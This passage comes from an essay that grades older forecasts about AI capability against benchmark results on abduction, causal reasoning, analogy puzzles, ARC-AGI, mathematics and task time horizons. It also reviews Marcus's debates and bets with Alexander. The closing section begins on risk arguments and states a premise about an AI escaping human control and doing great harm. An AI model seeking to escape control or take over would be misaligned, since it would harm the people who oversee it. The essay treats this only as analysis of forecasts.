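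Larson has kept to this view. In April 2026 he wrote in *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* (Larson, 2026) that the field had "mostly routed around" the problem of how words connect to things. *After AI* adds that the success of LLMs has taught us nothing interesting about our own intelligence. That may well be true, but the book's readers had understood it to make a claim about what machines could do.

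### Can models find explanations?

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on 27 existing sets of problems that call for abduction, from everyday stories to medical diagnosis, using 50 problems from each. The models were much better at recognising a good explanation than at producing one. On one set, which describes two events and asks what happened in between, they averaged 84.5 per cent when they chose from a list and 38.2 per cent when they had to write the explanation themselves.

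Some of that gap probably comes from the marking. Another LLM compared each written explanation with a single reference answer, so a reasonable explanation could be marked wrong. For example, if the reference answer blamed a hydrant for a wet street, someone who reasonably blamed a tanker would not get the mark.

The researchers also tested whether models correct a guess as they see more evidence, the habit Larson had stressed to FARSIGHT. They gave each model 15 to 25 clues about a hacking group over four to six turns, and asked after every turn which group it was. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs, the model named the same group throughout. A wrong first guess became a correct final answer in only seven runs, and a correct first guess became a wrong final answer in two. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 44 per cent of its final answers correct.

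This supports Larson, with some reservations. For these runs, the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning or, where they couldn't, set it to the minimum. They did not test the strongest models of the time, and they left out sets on which current models already score near the maximum. The collection therefore shows what is still hard, but gives little evidence of how much models have mastered.

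One of the sets suits Larson's argument well, because Broad compares abduction to the guesswork of Sherlock Holmes. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2023) collects 191 short mystery stories from a website where visitors try to solve them. Visitors picked the right solution 47 per cent of the time on average, and the best of them more than 80 per cent. GPT-4 got 38 per cent. In the tests by Salimi and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast model well short of Google's best, got 73.3 per cent of a sample right. The stories have been online for years, so some of the gain could come from the model having seen them in training, but a model built by learning from data now does better on these mysteries than the average visitor. The philosopher Floridi and his co-authors (2025) hold that LLMs only appear to reason by abduction, but their claim is about the models' inner workings.

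### Causes and effects

Larson's shooting example was about cause and effect, where the evidence conflicts sharply. Researchers have often tested models with CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions about causes. Each question comes with a description of what influences what and some probabilities. Recent reasoning models regularly score over 90 per cent.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) removed from test questions the description of what influences what, which is needed to answer them properly. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points better than guessing. Many of the questions could be answered by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question contained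 "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no grasp of language, scored 87 per cent after training on superficial features of the questions.

Details that should not matter also changed the models' answers. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but got it wrong almost every time after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

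On CounterBench, a similar set of questions by other researchers, the leading models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, about what random guessing would get. The random forest scored 79.1 per cent without having trained on CounterBench, so these questions must contain surface patterns too, and CounterBench is not a clean measure of causal reasoning either. The models' low scores on it therefore don't prove that they can't reason about causes, although high scores on CLadder are still poor evidence that they do.

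*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) used a better design. Its program invents a new causal system for each problem, has a language model write a story around it, and generates a table of data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion, but the type of soil affects both and the economists cannot observe it. The model being tested works as an agent with programming tools. It has to decide whether the question can be answered from the data, and then either estimate the effect or decline to answer.

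GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did best on the questions with a right or wrong answer. The more realistic of the two exams had 34 of these. Astra averaged 96.1 per cent over three runs and got 32 right every time. The next most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 26 right every time. On a harder exam Astra averaged 90.4 per cent. In further tests with ten attempts at each task, its success on such questions barely varied, while two other models often solved a problem on one attempt and missed it on the next.

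Larson's complaint about invented causal links still has some support. The most common reasoning error in both exams was claiming that the data settled a causal question when they did not. The models were also overconfident about their numbers. Ranges that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so less often, and about three quarters of the misses were ranges centred on the right value but too narrow. This was Astra's weakest area.

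### Analogies between strings of letters

Mitchell expected machines to fall short for a different reason. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on a main theme of her book, she wrote that no AI system at the time was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. An abstraction is what several cases have in common, and an analogy applies it to a new case.

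Her favourite examples come from her doctoral work with Hofstadter. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people answer *ijl*, because they see the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Someone could answer *ijd*, on the rule "replace the last letter with d", but few people find that natural. A harder version applies the same change to *iijjkk*. To get *iijjll*, the solver has to treat each pair as a single letter.

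In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most such puzzles. Critics suspected that the model had relied on the many alphabetical sequences in its training text, so they scrambled the alphabet. With the letters in the order x, b, q, m, t, if *xbq* changes to *xbm*, then *bqm* should change to *bqt*. The abstract rule is the same, but familiar sequences no longer help.

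Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that models could also solve the puzzles with scrambled alphabets. They let GPT-4 write and run short programs to look up positions in the new alphabet. They argued that these puzzles test counting as well as analogy, and that the earlier failures were in the counting.

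Mitchell and Martha Lewis responded in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave people and GPT models the same letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet and in an unfamiliar one, after testing whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet. On simple puzzles, people did about as well with the unfamiliar alphabet as with the ordinary one, while the models' scores fell sharply. On complex puzzles, both did badly even with the ordinary alphabet, so the contrast was smaller. In analogies between stories, the models' choices also depended on the order of the answers.

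Under the rule that a claim about method needs a test without tools, Lewis and Mitchell had the stronger case. But the rule does not apply to Mitchell's own sentence, which was about AI systems in general, and a system that writes a program to look up letters is still an AI system. All the GPT models in the dispute also predate reinforcement learning on reasoning, so the result is little evidence about the models of 2026.

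### Puzzles made of coloured grids

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of visual puzzles for testing abstraction in machines, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, every "before" grid might contain a closed blue loop, and every "after" grid the same loop filled in yellow. If the new grid has three loops, one with a gap in it, the solver must fill the two closed loops and leave the third alone, with every square correct. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles helps little.

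GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in the original ARC test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 52 cents a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025, the best systems at first scored below 10 per cent. In February 2026 Google announced a verified score of 77.1 per cent on it for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. People can solve every game. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In July its successor, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.16 per cent.

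*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) gives two scores for the model from the day of its launch, 3 September. Each depends on a harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game, keeps a record of what has happened and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it has in front of it at any moment. The record grows during a long game, and the model can lose track of a door it has already tried if that part of the record drops out of its context.

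The foundation rightly treats the Standard figure as the one to use for comparing models. The 99.9 per cent score is fair evidence for a claim about what AI systems can do, because such a claim covers the whole product. OpenAI has described the test as saturated, while the foundation has declined to call Astra a general intelligence.

A model can solve a grid puzzle correctly using the wrong rule. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, asked models to state the rule along with their answers to a simpler set of grid puzzles. The best models were about as accurate as people when they received the grids as text. But compared with people's rules, theirs more often relied on superficial features and less often matched the abstraction the puzzles' designers intended. This is good evidence that models reach some answers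 differently from people, though the models tested are at least a year old.

### Mathematics

The claim that learning from data cannot produce real reasoning is hardest to defend in mathematics. Competition organisers write new problems each year, so the solutions are not in any model's training data, and markers can check whether a proof is correct.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the best school students six problems over two days. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had solved five of the six for 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal, and that the olympiad's own markers had confirmed the score. OpenAI reported the same result for an experimental model whose proofs former medallists had marked. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the students' time limit. A year earlier, Google's systems had worked in a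 formal computer language, taken up to three days on some problems and reached a silver-medal score.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests mathematics beyond school level. Mathematicians wrote its Tier 4 problems to be as hard as short research projects. When Epoch released the 50-problem tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent that month and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

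These two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems. The errors can account for little of the rise. If 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were unsolvable as written, a model that solved 5 per cent of the whole tier solved about 9 per cent of the sound ones ($0.05/0.58 \approx 0.086$). OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and can see many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch keeps some back as a check. This is a reason to trust the exact figure less, but it cannot explain how a model solved a problem that OpenAI had never seen. FrontierMath answers are numbers or other objects that a program can check, so the test, unlike the olympiad, does not show whether a model can write a proof.

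Checking a proof is deduction, which computers have always been good at, but finding one involves guessing which of countless approaches might work. This is close to how Larson describes abduction, so calling mathematics deduction is a weak defence of his view. A better defence is that mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, whereas nobody can do that for guesses about why a street is wet. The results therefore refute the idea that systems built by learning cannot reason their way to something new, but they leave more room for doubt about guesswork where nobody can check the answer.

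### Kiwis and jagged intelligence

In her Yale Review essay, Mitchell argues for doubt using a much easier math problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". How many does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

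Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems and found that every model they tested did worse, by up to 65 per cent. They concluded that the models were imitating steps of reasoning from their training data. Schoolchildren also tend to use every number in a word problem, relevant or not, so the mistake does not prove that the models weren't reasoning. But a model that can manage university mathematics should not make it as often as these did.

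Asking a 2026 model about Oliver's kiwis would show little, because the problem is now famous. The "hard-working" example from Clarke and colleagues is fresher evidence, since it involves a model from December 2025 and a change that no human reader would notice. It shows that sensitivity to irrelevant wording persisted for at least a year after the Apple study, on questions that models may have learned to answer by shortcut. Astra's steady results on newly generated causal problems suggest that this sensitivity has decreased in the best models. Neither finding measures how often an irrelevant detail in an ordinary question misleads the newest models.

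Mitchell calls the general pattern "jagged intelligence". When a person is good at one thing, others can usually predict that they will be competent at similar things, but they can't do this with AI systems. The same system may beat most people at advanced mathematics but fail an elementary problem, or summarize a real book well and then summarize a nonexistent one with equal confidence. She accepts the medals and high scores but objects to what people infer from them, because a test of average accuracy on fixed tasks is little evidence of how a system would perform in a job where tasks overlap and circumstances change. Horgan's report of Larson's talk contains much the same complaint in blunter language.

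METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, has put numbers on part of this. It times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon at 50 per cent is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

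where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ says how steeply success drops.

METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points give a very gentle slope, with a $\beta$ of about 0.58. On that curve the model would fail more than a quarter of the tasks that take a person one hour, but complete half of those that take nearly five. A person who can do five-hour tasks half the time would rarely fail so many one-hour ones, and this difference is how jaggedness appears in aggregate. Because these estimates are averages, they do not measure how consistently the model does any one task.

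Both the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have been growing fast. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80 per cent horizon. Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon was about 10.7 times its 80 per cent horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If that pace continues, a model that can do a task four times in five arrives about 14 months after one that can do it half the time. That is a long wait for a hospital or a bank, but short compared with the timescales the books suggested.

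### Grades

Larson gave FARSIGHT two tests of machine intelligence: holding a conversation with real understanding, and getting a robot or driverless car through changing surroundings. By October 2023 he thought ChatGPT could pass for a person with an unsuspecting questioner, but that falls short of the understanding his first test requires, and results from LLMs do not settle the second. His claim about where current methods lead is therefore still undecided. Read literally, his statement that nobody knows how to program abduction has held, because engineers trained these models without writing down how to find an explanation. But he was wrong to conclude that machines would be unable to perform abduction until someone knew how to program it.

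The table gives separate grades for peak ability, meaning what the best systems can do on a good test, and for reliability.

| Claim | Kind | Peak ability | Reliability | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book's language problems will not fall soon (Larson, as Horgan reports) | Distance | Failed | Undecided | Larson's own concessions in 2023 and 2026; he still calls the errors "fatal" |
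| Machines do no better than chance on Winograd schemas (Larson, as Dembski reports) | Description | Failed | Not at issue | RoBERTa scored 90.1 per cent in 2019 |
| Nobody knows how to program abduction (Larson) | Description | Held | Not at issue | Training produced the ability to choose explanations without a theory of it |
| Learning from data cannot yield abduction (Larson) | Method | Failed for choosing an explanation; undecided for inventing one | Undecided | 73.3 per cent on detective stories, against 47 for the average visitor; models seldom revised a first guess |
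| Current methods cannot reach general intelligence (Larson) | Method | Undecided | Undecided | Evidence on LLMs bears on only one of his two tests; olympiad and FrontierMath results count against him |
| No AI is close to humanlike abstraction and analogy (Mitchell) | Description | True when written but overtaken | Undecided | 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3; superficial rules in 2025 models |

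## Claims that deep learning would not be enough

Larson thought that progress towards general intelligence had to wait for a theory of abduction. Marcus and Davis, Wooldridge, and Russell each described something else they thought deep learning lacked. These claims are about methods, so high scores alone don't settle them. A grader also has to find out what engineers added to get those scores.

### What the authors thought was missing

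In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, Marcus and Davis named three gaps. One was what linguists call compositionality, building the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. In "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth", the number and the unit combine into a length, and the whole sentence means that this length separates the two bodies. They wrote that deep learning had only separate features without structure, so a network could learn that dogs have tails and legs without representing a dog as an animal composed of parts.

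Another gap was background knowledge. A network can label photographs without any other knowledge, but readers draw on what they know about the world to understand almost every sentence. The last gap was the cognitive model, the picture of a story that readers build as they go. A reader of *Farmer Boy* starts mental records for Almanzo, his father, Mr Thompson and the wallet, updates them as things happen, and uses them to answer questions or retell the story.

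Marcus and Davis also doubted end-to-end learning, in which one network turns inputs directly into outputs. A traditional self-driving car has separate parts for finding objects, predicting what other drivers will do and choosing an action, while an end-to-end car turns camera images straight into steering. They did not want to return to older methods alone, either. A hand-written template can pick out the distance to the moon from a sentence worded one way, but it fails on "The moon orbits the earth at a distance of 240,000 miles".

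Wooldridge compared the trouble with Proust to Cyc, a decades-long project to give a computer everyday knowledge. He wrote that Cyc's supporters had seen the need for knowledge early, but that neural-network researchers could reply that Cyc hadn't worked out so well. He thought deep learning would be part of the solution, but that a proper one needed more than a larger network, more processing power or more text. He suspected that it would need "explicitly represented knowledge", meaning facts stored in a form that a program can look up and reason with.

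Russell's target was human-level AI in general. He wrote in *Human Compatible* that getting there was not a matter of "more engineers, more data, and bigger computers". If the world's best researchers combined all their best ideas with unlimited resources, the result would still break in the real world. He described four missing abilities:

1. **Language and common sense.** Reading takes knowledge, and most knowledge comes from reading, so a machine has trouble getting started.
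2. **Cumulative learning.** Physicists detected two black holes merging because they could build on centuries of concepts such as mass and charge. Russell thought that no network could get there from raw sensory data alone.
3. **Discovering actions.** People plan with large units such as "apply for a visa", each of which contains millions of small movements. A machine would have to invent such units for itself.
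4. **Managing mental activity.** A thinker has to choose what to think about next, and programs did this well only in simple settings such as the board game Go.

In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell called planning over long periods the most important missing breakthrough, since even driving to work takes tens of millions of motor decisions. He refused to say when the breakthroughs would come, because they could come overnight. In *Human Compatible*, he gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

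### What engineers added

A symbolic component is a program that follows explicit rules, such as a calculator, a database or a proof checker. Marcus calls a system that combines a neural network with a symbolic component "neurosymbolic". The table classifies the main additions since 2017 as scaling, new ways of designing or training networks, or symbolic components.

| Addition | In wide use from about | What it does | Type |
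|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2018 | Lets each position in a text draw on the others | New network design |
| More data, parameters and computation | 2019 | Lowers the error in predicting text | Scaling |
| Instruction training | 2022 | Rewards answers that people prefer | New training method |
| Web search | 2023 | Brings current documents into the model's context | Mostly symbolic |
| Running code | 2023 | Calculates, sorts and filters exactly | Symbolic |
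| Proof checkers | 2024 | Accept or reject each step of a formal proof | Symbolic |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 2024 | Rewards long written reasoning that ends in a right answer | New training method |
| Agent software | 2025 | Runs the model repeatedly, carries out its requests and keeps records | Symbolic |

Google published the transformer two years before *Rebooting AI* and *Human Compatible* came out. Reinforcement learning had already helped AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat a champion in 2016. Engineers therefore made most of these gains by combining known ideas at a much larger scale. This counts against Wooldridge's forecast of breakthroughs "at least as dramatic as deep learning itself". Still, anyone who thinks reinforcement learning on reasoning changed the field as much as deep learning did could call his forecast correct.

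### Networks on their own

On one reading, the claims failed because networks trained on text did what the books had ruled out. The best evidence comes from models working without tools. GPT-3 was largely a scaled-up GPT-2, and it scored 88.3 per cent on Winograd schemas, up from GPT-2's 70.7 per cent. GPT-4o answered almost every question about short texts when the answer depended on an unstated fact, such as which city an opera house is in. Wooldridge and the other two authors had thought deep learning was poorly suited to supplying such knowledge. In these cases the knowledge came from more text and larger networks, without a table of facts.

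Russell described NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University program that built up explicit knowledge by reading the web from 2010 to 2018. It collected over 120 million beliefs but had confidence in only 3 per cent of them, about 3.6 million, and people had to remove entries such as "Nepal is a country also known as United States". Russell thought NELL's basic process was right, since a program with enough facts can work out what a new sentence means and so learn more. He thought better representations of facts, and some knowledge entered by hand, might eventually make it work. LLMs avoid the problem of needing facts in order to learn facts because they don't build a list of beliefs. Their training adjusts grammar and facts together, and a mistaken fact makes the next prediction slightly worse.

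One of Russell's examples was out of date before his book went on sale. He had described Project Aristo, the Allen Institute's attempt to build a program that could pass school science exams, with questions such as whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is best for a roller-skate race. In September 2019 the institute announced that Aristo had correctly answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade exam, mainly thanks to BERT and similar networks.

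The mathematical olympiad offers a direct comparison between a hybrid and a neural network alone. Google's silver-medal entry in 2024 relied partly on AlphaProof, which combines a neural network with a proof checker. Google's and OpenAI's gold-medal models in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and OpenAI said its model worked without tools or the internet. Automatic checks probably helped to train both models, so rule-following programs may have contributed then. But Marcus and Davis's claim was about what a deep-learning system could do, and these systems did not need a proof checker during the exam.

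### Networks with tools

On the other reading, the books were right because the best systems combine deep learning with other methods. The dispute over letter puzzles supports this, since GPT-4 could handle puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet once it could write and run short programs. Marcus and Davis had wanted this kind of help for the McDonald's question.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, can be used to roughly separate the effect of better models from that of the harness, the software around the model. Better models raised the best score from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months, and changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. The harness mattered a great deal, but it would have been of little use to the models available in March.

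Wooldridge wanted explicit knowledge, and Marcus and Davis wanted cognitive models built on common sense. Calling a program gives an LLM exact calculation, storage and checking instead. The LLM still relies on its parameters to know that people keep wallets in their pockets, and to decide which program to write. So the hybrids support the authors' claims about calculation, but offer little support for their claims about common sense.

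Russell's list is even harder to match with this history. His account of actions explains why LLMs can plan at all. He wrote that language already contains a "library" of actions, and a model acquires that library by training on text. But he also wanted machines to invent actions that have no names yet. Reinforcement learning on reasoning is the nearest thing to the fourth ability on his list, because it teaches a model to try an approach, check it and give it up. Six months after ChatGPT's release, Russell told CNN (2023) that language models were one piece of a jigsaw puzzle, and that nobody knew the shape of the piece because nobody knew what was going on inside the models.

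### Alexander and Marcus

In June 2022, Alexander's *My Bet* described a cycle in the argument about scaling, in which a company releases a model, Marcus shows that it fails at something trivial, and a bigger version of the same kind of model then succeeds. Alexander retested nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and counted five to seven successes, depending on how strictly he judged the answers. For each, he also tried a similar prompt of his own, to check that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's examples.

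Some of the remaining failures were arguable. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", where Marcus wanted "English". Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely say they are fluent in English, so "Spanish" is a reasonable continuation. When he rewrote the prompt to ask about a person's most likely first language, the model gave English.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a right answer to any given prompt had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He denied that this mattered much, because the systems still had no cognitive models of the world and there had been "zero qualitative change". He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, assuming it had the same design with more data. He called language models "inherently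 weak at understanding the physical and psychological world" unless they were joined to symbolic systems, as in Jurassic-X, a hybrid from the Israeli company AI21. He added, "If that ever changes, I can retire."

Alexander turned the bet down because he expected Marcus to win it. He disagreed with Marcus about what the models' failures prove. GPT-2 had roughly 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly 100 billion, and he put the human brain at 100 trillion, a figure he called "irresponsible". If a network 100,000 times smaller than a brain reasons badly, and one 1,000 times smaller reasons noticeably better, he saw no reason to conclude that a brain-sized one would fail. Marcus could not name a type of problem that larger models would never solve. Alexander also gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right against GPT-3's 63, and he asked whether she had a model of the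 world.

This argument shows that GPT-3's failures were weak evidence against scaling, but not that scaling would work, which Alexander thought was close to a 50-50 chance. Marcus thought modelling the world was a separate skill that someone has to add, while Alexander thought it grows out of pattern-matching as a network gets larger, much as people only sometimes manage strict logic.

He ended by forecasting a 90 per cent chance that the first widely accepted human-level AI would descend from deep learning, a 66 per cent chance that it would do so without a shift towards deliberately added neurosymbolic systems, and a 40 per cent chance that it would need no further major shift at all. By subtraction, he gave 24 per cent to a deep-learning descendant of the hybrid kind that Marcus wanted, and 26 per cent to one that needed some other new idea. Reinforcement learning on reasoning is a good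 candidate for that idea, which makes the 40 per cent forecast look worse than it did in 2022. The outcome of the 66 per cent forecast depends on whether giving a model a code interpreter counts as the neurosymbolic shift he meant.

### A bet on five pictures

Alexander did make a bet with a reader called Vitor, who thought that image generators got scenes wrong because they had no model of the world. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best image generator five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. The loser would pay $100, although Surge AI, a company that later judged some of the pictures, says the sum was $3,000. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle disputes.

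DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of the time, got none of them right, and tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Three months later Alexander, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, announced that Google's Imagen had got three right. Surge's graders gave him only one, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the basketball looked more orange than red, and he agreed to wait. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave a win that year a 90 per cent chance, but the question resolved as "No" because DALL-E 3 got only two right. In December 2024 *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* scored a later version of Imagen at four out of five, while Alexander gave it three.

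Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly in June 2025, each on the first try, and that Gwern agreed Alexander had won. The first tries matter because the terms were lenient enough for a fairly unreliable generator to win. A generator that gets a scene right only one time in five has about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts ($1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$).

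The bet's terms did not test whether the improvement came from larger models. Alexander had predicted a generator "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". OpenAI says that DALL-E works by diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a picture, and that GPT-4o generates pictures in sequence, as it does text. The bet's outcome shows that deep learning could meet Vitor's test, but not how much of the gain came from the new method.

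In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but called the bet stupid. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years and that a company can train its model on any known problem. He asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times. He admitted that GPT-4o was much better than DALL-E 2. Alexander's harder prompt, a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key, also came out slightly wrong. Marcus had the better argument on compositionality in general, since a person who can draw one such scene can usually follow the instructions for another.

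Marcus then predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and he has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on the state of AI at that date. In 2022 he had made a horse riding an astronaut a standard hard case for image generators. Willison (2026) published a picture that OpenAI's newer generator drew in April, in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle. The astronaut has prehensile toes, and nobody can judge the generator's reliability from a single picture that someone chose to post.

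### Marcus in 2026

Marcus now presents the hybrids as his victory. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues that the advance is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After its source code leaked, he pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it one large set of IF-THEN rules with 486 branch points. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling", he wrote. He had made a similar case about two reasoning models in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. In May, Marcus (2026) called the trend "absolute vindication".

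Marcus held this position before ChatGPT was released. In the 2019 chapter he called for classical list operations, and he made the exception for Jurassic-X five months before the release. He is also right that he had said deep learning would need supplementing, which is a weaker claim than saying it would be useless. Critics who quote only "Deep learning is not going to solve this problem" leave this out.

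His definition, however, is very broad. Almost all software contains IF-THEN rules, and *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls the approach a "broad church". Under a loose enough definition, even Talk to Books, which Marcus and Davis had used as an example of failure, was a hybrid, because it combined learned vectors with a database lookup. If a network joined to any conventional program counts as a hybrid, the claim that AI would need hybrids was already true in 2019, so it predicts nothing.

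*Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* makes a more limited claim for the approach. Marcus reports an experiment in which a hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival on a planning task, but notes that the hybrid was built only for that purpose. He calls neurosymbolic methods a starting point, not a panacea, and says the knowledge, reasoning and world models he asked for in 2020 are still to come. On that view, Claude Code vindicates only part of his programme, and the missing parts are close to what the 2019 chapter called common sense and cognitive models.

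### Grades

Wording matters more for claims about method than for the others, because two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the method was deep learning. The last column gives a version of each claim that evidence could have settled.

| Claim | Grade | Deciding evidence | Wording that would have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning will not learn to reconstruct what a text leaves unsaid (Marcus and Davis) | Undecided | GPT-4o nearly perfect on short texts; models of 2024 and 2025 much worse on long ones | No network working without tools will answer new questions about an unfamiliar novel as consistently as a careful reader |
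| Deep learning is missing compositionality (Marcus and Davis) | Undecided | Five prompts solved in 2025; harder ones failed the same month | No network will draw new scenes with ten specified details correctly nine times in ten |
| Deep learning has no good way to use background knowledge (Marcus and Davis) | Failed | GPT-3 on Winograd schemas; GPT-4o on unstated facts | Clear enough as written |
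| Deep learning cannot build a cognitive model (Marcus and Davis) | Not gradable | Researchers disagree about what correct answers reveal | No network will keep track of who has what through a story of fifty events |
| Larger networks and more text will not supply the knowledge a text requires (Wooldridge) | Failed | The same results as for background knowledge | Clear enough as written, though he hedged it with "I think" |
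| Breakthroughs as dramatic as deep learning, probably with explicit knowledge, must come first (Wooldridge) | Undecided | Most of the later ideas existed before the book; no settled result on Proust | No system will match professional translators of new novels unless it stores facts that people can read and edit |
| More data and bigger computers alone will not produce human-level AI (Russell) | Held | Later gains also took new training methods and tools, and the best systems still fall short of people in some areas | Clear enough as written, given a test of human level |
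| Language and common sense need conceptual breakthroughs (Russell) | Failed for school exams; undecided for long documents | Aristo in 2019; weak results on whole books in 2024 | No program will pass a given exam until someone invents a new way to represent facts |
| So do cumulative learning, discovering actions and managing thought (Russell) | Undecided | LLMs take most concepts and actions from human text; reasoning models partly manage their own thinking | A robot will not discover standing up by itself, which is close to his own example |

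## Which risk verdicts rested on the capability claims

Marcus and Davis told readers of *Rebooting AI* not to fear a robot takeover, partly because robots still had trouble with doorknobs. Domingos's reason was that machines have no will of their own. Robots that learn to open doors weaken the first argument but not the second. A mistaken claim about what AI could do therefore counts against a risk verdict only if the author used it to support the verdict.

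To find out whether an author's risk verdict rested on a capability claim, a grader can list the argument's premises, cross out any that have failed, and see whether the rest still support the conclusion. An undecided premise stays in but carries less weight. Popular books seldom state every premise, so the grader has to supply the missing ones and should choose the most modest ones that make the argument work.

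The authors gave four main reasons for playing down the danger: dangerous AI was a long way off, machines have no drive to dominate, engineers would keep control, and the real danger came from weak AI and people who misuse it. Most relied on more than one.

### The argument from distance

In 2015 Domingos and his colleague Dan Weld explained why they thought fears of a machine takeover were greatly exaggerated. According to the University of Washington's *UW CSE's Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld* (2015), they pointed to the state of AI research and to a difference in thinking. People use common sense and can apply their intelligence to many purposes, while programming and human goals confine a machine. The part about common sense is an argument from distance, and other authors of the period used versions of it:

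1. An AI could escape human control and do great harm only if it had common sense.
2. AI with common sense is far off.
3. People could prepare for such an AI in much less time than it will take to arrive.
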